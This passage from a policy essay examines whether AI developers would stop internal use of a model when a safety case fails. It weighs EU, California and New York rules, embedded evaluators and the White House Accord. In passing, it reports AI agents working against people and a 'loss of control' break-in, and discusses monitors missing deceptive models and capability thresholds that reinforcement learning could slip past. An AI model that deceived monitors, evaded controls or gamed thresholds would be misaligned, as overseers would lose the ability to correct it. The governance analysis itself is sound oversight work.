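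His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that he supports a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he favors restricting exports of advanced chips to help prevent this.

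Amodei writes that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training or technical progress. But he does not explain what a company should do if the evaluators will not confirm it. If the company had to wait, pacing would become a conditional pause. If it could carry on, the evaluators' confirmation would be only advice. A safety-case requirement raises the same choice, even if it is called pacing.

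Amodei (2026) was firmer about pauses in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he would notice if it stopped being true. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would help show whether he could accept a strict safety-case rule that bound all developers. He could if he objects only to one side pausing alone, but not if he thinks the benefits are too great to delay.

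### What 2026 shows about the prediction

Greenblatt treated companies' silence about slowing down as evidence that they would not stop, though he allowed that views might shift as AI became more capable. Companies have since become much more willing to discuss slowing down, so that evidence no longer holds. In September, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

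OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety during its August pause. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had delayed both its next pre-training run and the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

Their length still fits Greenblatt's prediction of short delays. His argument concerned stops of many years, and Anthropic's six weeks are about 4% of three years. Outsiders also cannot check most of the dates, so it is unclear how much development slowed. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

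None of these stops really tested Greenblatt's main claim. No company has announced AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and none stopped because a high-assurance safety case had failed. Greenblatt did expect some companies to hold back if someone caught a model clearly working against people. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to that in July, and the company resumed most of the affected work within weeks, after strengthening its controls. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have waited for years if those controls had looked hopeless.

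The record so far better supports the view that companies change a requirement before they let it stop them for long. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, before it had to choose between pausing and changing the commitment for any model. Karnofsky, who defended that change, wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy. Greenblatt, who was much more worried about the risks, had reached nearly the same conclusion a year earlier.

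Anthropic then voluntarily delayed its next pre-training run, nine months after it had dropped the commitment. Karnofsky's supporters could take this as a sign that a company with flexible rules will still slow down when it sees a reason. But a company that chooses its own delay will probably choose one it can tolerate. The coding-agent company's leaders would have little reason to rewrite the rule if a failed safety case delayed them by 12 days, but if it delayed them by three years while their competitors kept working, they would probably rewrite it within the first few months.

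## Can anyone outside the company enforce the consequence?

Leaders who can rewrite a rule when it becomes burdensome will reliably follow it only if someone else can hold them to it. As of the end of 2026, outsiders have little power to do so. A European Union rule probably requires a developer to stop, but it may not cover a model the developer never sells. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework the developer published, although the developer may change the framework first. Outside assessors can inspect some of the work and publish findings, but they cannot switch a model off.

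Suppose the coding-agent company's framework forbids internal use when the risk is above 1 in 10,000. Its team estimates the risk at 1 in 4,000, and its leaders let the 400 engineers use the agent anyway. An outsider's options depend on where the company does business.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

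Under Measure 4.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks until it finds them acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a safety case does. Read literally, the measure would stop the 400 engineers from using the agent.

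The wording is weaker on what stopping involves. The measure lists holding a model back from the market, restricting its sale, withdrawing it and recalling it, but not taking it away from staff, so a company could argue that extra monitoring was an adequate response.

The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code requires it to justify them and leave a safety margin. The company must send its framework, and every update, to the EU's AI Office, which can dispute whether the criteria are good enough. If the company raised its limit to 1 in 3,000, it would still have to show that the new limit meets the Code's standard.

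EU rules are least certain to apply to models that never go on sale. The AI Act regulates products, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) also excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so lawyers could argue either side. The Code probably covers staff use of a model that the company sells or is about to sell in Europe, but it is much less certain to cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release.

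Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It has no express power to order staff to stop using the model, but a company facing such a fine might well stop.

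### California's SB 53

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

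The law does not set a level of risk at which internal use must stop. A company's framework could require a careful review but let an executive approve internal use whatever the review finds, and the company would comply by holding the review. The coding-agent company is in breach only because its own framework sets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Even then, the state would have to find out that the company's leaders had ignored their own limit. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the office has no power to halt the use they describe. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the state may be most likely to find out from an employee.

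The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If each of the 400 engineers spent $600 a day on agents, about what OpenAI's median researcher spends, the company would spend that much in just over four days. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted each day of use as a separate violation, but it is unclear whether one would.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework. If the team lowered its estimate to get under the limit, and the company then told the public it had met the limit, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it is hard to prove that an estimate based on judgment was dishonest.

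OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework, written in response to California's SB 53, covers internal use only in some cases. A court might treat the two as one commitment, but OpenAI could argue that only the newer document is enforceable under SB 53.

ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may lead to penalties or restrictions, but it began four months after the break-in, and no law had required OpenAI to convince the state that its evaluation was safe before running it.

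### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came much closer to a duty to stop, because it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final version allows larger fines for repeated violations, but it still relies on the company to write and follow its own framework.

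The answer appears to be the same under Illinois' SB 315. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed SB 315 with the California and New York laws as state measures that OpenAI had supported. He urged other states to converge on the safeguards these laws share.

| Text | Must the developer stop if it cannot show that internal use is safe? | Can it loosen its own rule first? | Maximum fine |
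|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, with the AI Act | Probably, if the model is or will be on the European market; doubtful otherwise | Yes, but it must justify the new rule to the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

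### How a revision removes the breach

Under the state laws, the coding-agent company could avoid a violation by raising its risk limit before its engineers use the agent. On Monday, the board raises the limit to 1 in 3,000. On Tuesday, the engineers start using the agent, which now meets the limit. Under SB 53, the company has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public may not learn of the change until the engineers have been using the agent for a month. If the company had let the engineers use the agent on Monday and raised the limit on Tuesday, it would have broken the law for a day.

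The law requires a justification but does not let the state reject a poor one. The company could write that competitors were moving faster.

Holding a company to its own written commitments may also discourage it from making firm ones, since it cannot be fined for exceeding a limit it never set. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably have recommended the removal to reduce legal risk.

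Companies should arguably be allowed to amend their frameworks, because nobody yet knows how to write a good technical standard for internal use, and a legislature that fixed one in 2025 might have required the wrong tests. For this reason, SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. The duty to publish changes also has some value, because critics can compare the versions and embarrass a company that has weakened its commitments.

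A legislature could narrow the gap without writing a technical standard. It could require a company to give 90 days' public notice before loosening a rule, or keep the old rule in force for any model the company had already trained. The coding-agent company would then have to finish its safety case, restrict the use or wait.

Lawmakers can also put particular duties in the statute, where the company cannot revise them as it can its own framework. In August, OpenAI asked California to update SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI was already extending its own monitoring, so the change would require less new work from it than from a competitor that did not monitor. The requirement would still be a useful minimum, but it would not require a safety case, because a developer could monitor every session and still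 have no convincing argument that the monitor would catch a deceptive model.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

Any of these laws would work better if someone independent could see what happens inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that the risk depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal deployment. An outsider with only a copy of the model cannot check such procedures.

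On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI described the first four arrangements, which cover fairly specific topics, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
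| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

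Neither OpenAI nor the assessors describe any power to stop a model's use. If Apollo concluded that the monitors would miss a deceptive model, it could tell OpenAI and publish the conclusion. OpenAI's leaders would then decide whether staff could keep using the model.

Transluce's work comes closest to reviewing a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI will give Transluce safety-case documents as well as models and test results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will investigate how well the company's evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. If those evaluations were poor, any safety case that relied on them would be weaker. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models outsiders know least about. A longer follow-up planned for early 2027 would also cover how OpenAI uses evaluation results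 to decide whether to release a model.

The assessors' access to staff has drawn the most criticism. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter an employee from reporting that a manager had ignored a safety review.

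Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This would warn readers without telling them what the employee said.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. It also noted that OpenAI admits METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its tone warrants some caution, but both points are based on the published terms.

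Three former OpenAI safety researchers made a similar complaint. Mowshowitz reports that all three see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations, given Altman's promise. OpenAI had dismissed the three over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators, so they may be hostile to the company. But they had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face incident and knew how such access works in practice.

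In reply to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The programme also gives assessors much more time than the summer investigation, in which, according to Mother Jones, three researchers had six days on site. Apollo's six people will have around 500 person-days over four months, compared with 18 in the summer.

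As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission, because the state laws depend on that compliance. If OpenAI let staff use a model against its own rules, it would violate SB 53, but no assessor would be responsible for finding the violation.

### How Anthropic has carried out its pledge

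Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, considerably more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

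Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Since METR can report on practices, it could presumably tell the public if Anthropic ignored its own framework, which would give California's attorney general something to investigate.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing part of the company's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

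These terms took some negotiation. Reuters, whose report NDTV carried, had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

Both companies still choose their own evaluators, and either could presumably decline to renew an agreement with one it found too critical. An evaluator that depends on a developer for a large contract also has a reason to avoid harsh findings. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators.

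In September, California had two bills that addressed part of this problem, and Lehane endorsed both on OpenAI's behalf. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Such rules could make evaluators more trustworthy, but someone with legal authority would still have to act on the evaluators' findings.

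### The White House Accord

The US government's main initiative on these controls is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

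This could help with internal use, because the controls start during training and a board committee would hear about failures directly. But staff could keep using the model while the company fixed a problem, and the accord sets no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way of testing. OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, which suggests that little access may be enough to comply.

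The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress did only that, the law would require checks on a company's controls but would not specify what happens when the controls fail.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's five rules

Anthropic's first proposal for outside enforcement was a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to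 report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

Since the draft covered use as well as release, it might have applied to the coding agent. But a 1 in 4,000 chance of sabotage or escape over six months is hard to call an imminent danger, so the government probably could not have intervened. The draft also shifted the burden of proof from the developer to the government, which would have had to show that disaster was close before the 400 engineers had to stop using the agent.

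Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, which they argued would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). One advantage of a narrow blocking power, though, is that a government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked.

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed much broader powers in the second part of his essay on pacing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out his five rules:

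- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

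The last rule comes closest to having an outsider enforce the consequence of a failed safety case. If the coding agent passed a limit and the company could not show that its safeguards had kept up, the government could stop the 400 engineers from using the agent without proving that harm was imminent. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

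Amodei calls the proposal an "early outline". Legislators would still have to choose the limits, define a matching improvement and decide whether staff could use a model while the government reviewed it. Gupta writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the tests and audits could block unsafe systems from being deployed. If a law defined deployment as release to customers, as some company policies have, that power would not cover internal use.

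Some critics want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid arguments over individual safety cases for the systems it covered, but regulators would still need a way to tell which systems those were.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. It calls for shared safety standards that would include capability thresholds and limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate its safeguards at each threshold, which resembles a safety-case requirement for continued development.

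Infocom noted that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and Lehane wrote at the time that developers need shared standards for when to slow or stop. OpenAI may therefore expect a law to settle these questions. If companies ran the scheme themselves, a developer that failed to demonstrate its safeguards could leave.

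Enforcement would also need a measure of capability that outsiders can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. According to Infocom, Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed, and the model might never reach the threshold at which the developer had to show its safeguards. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.
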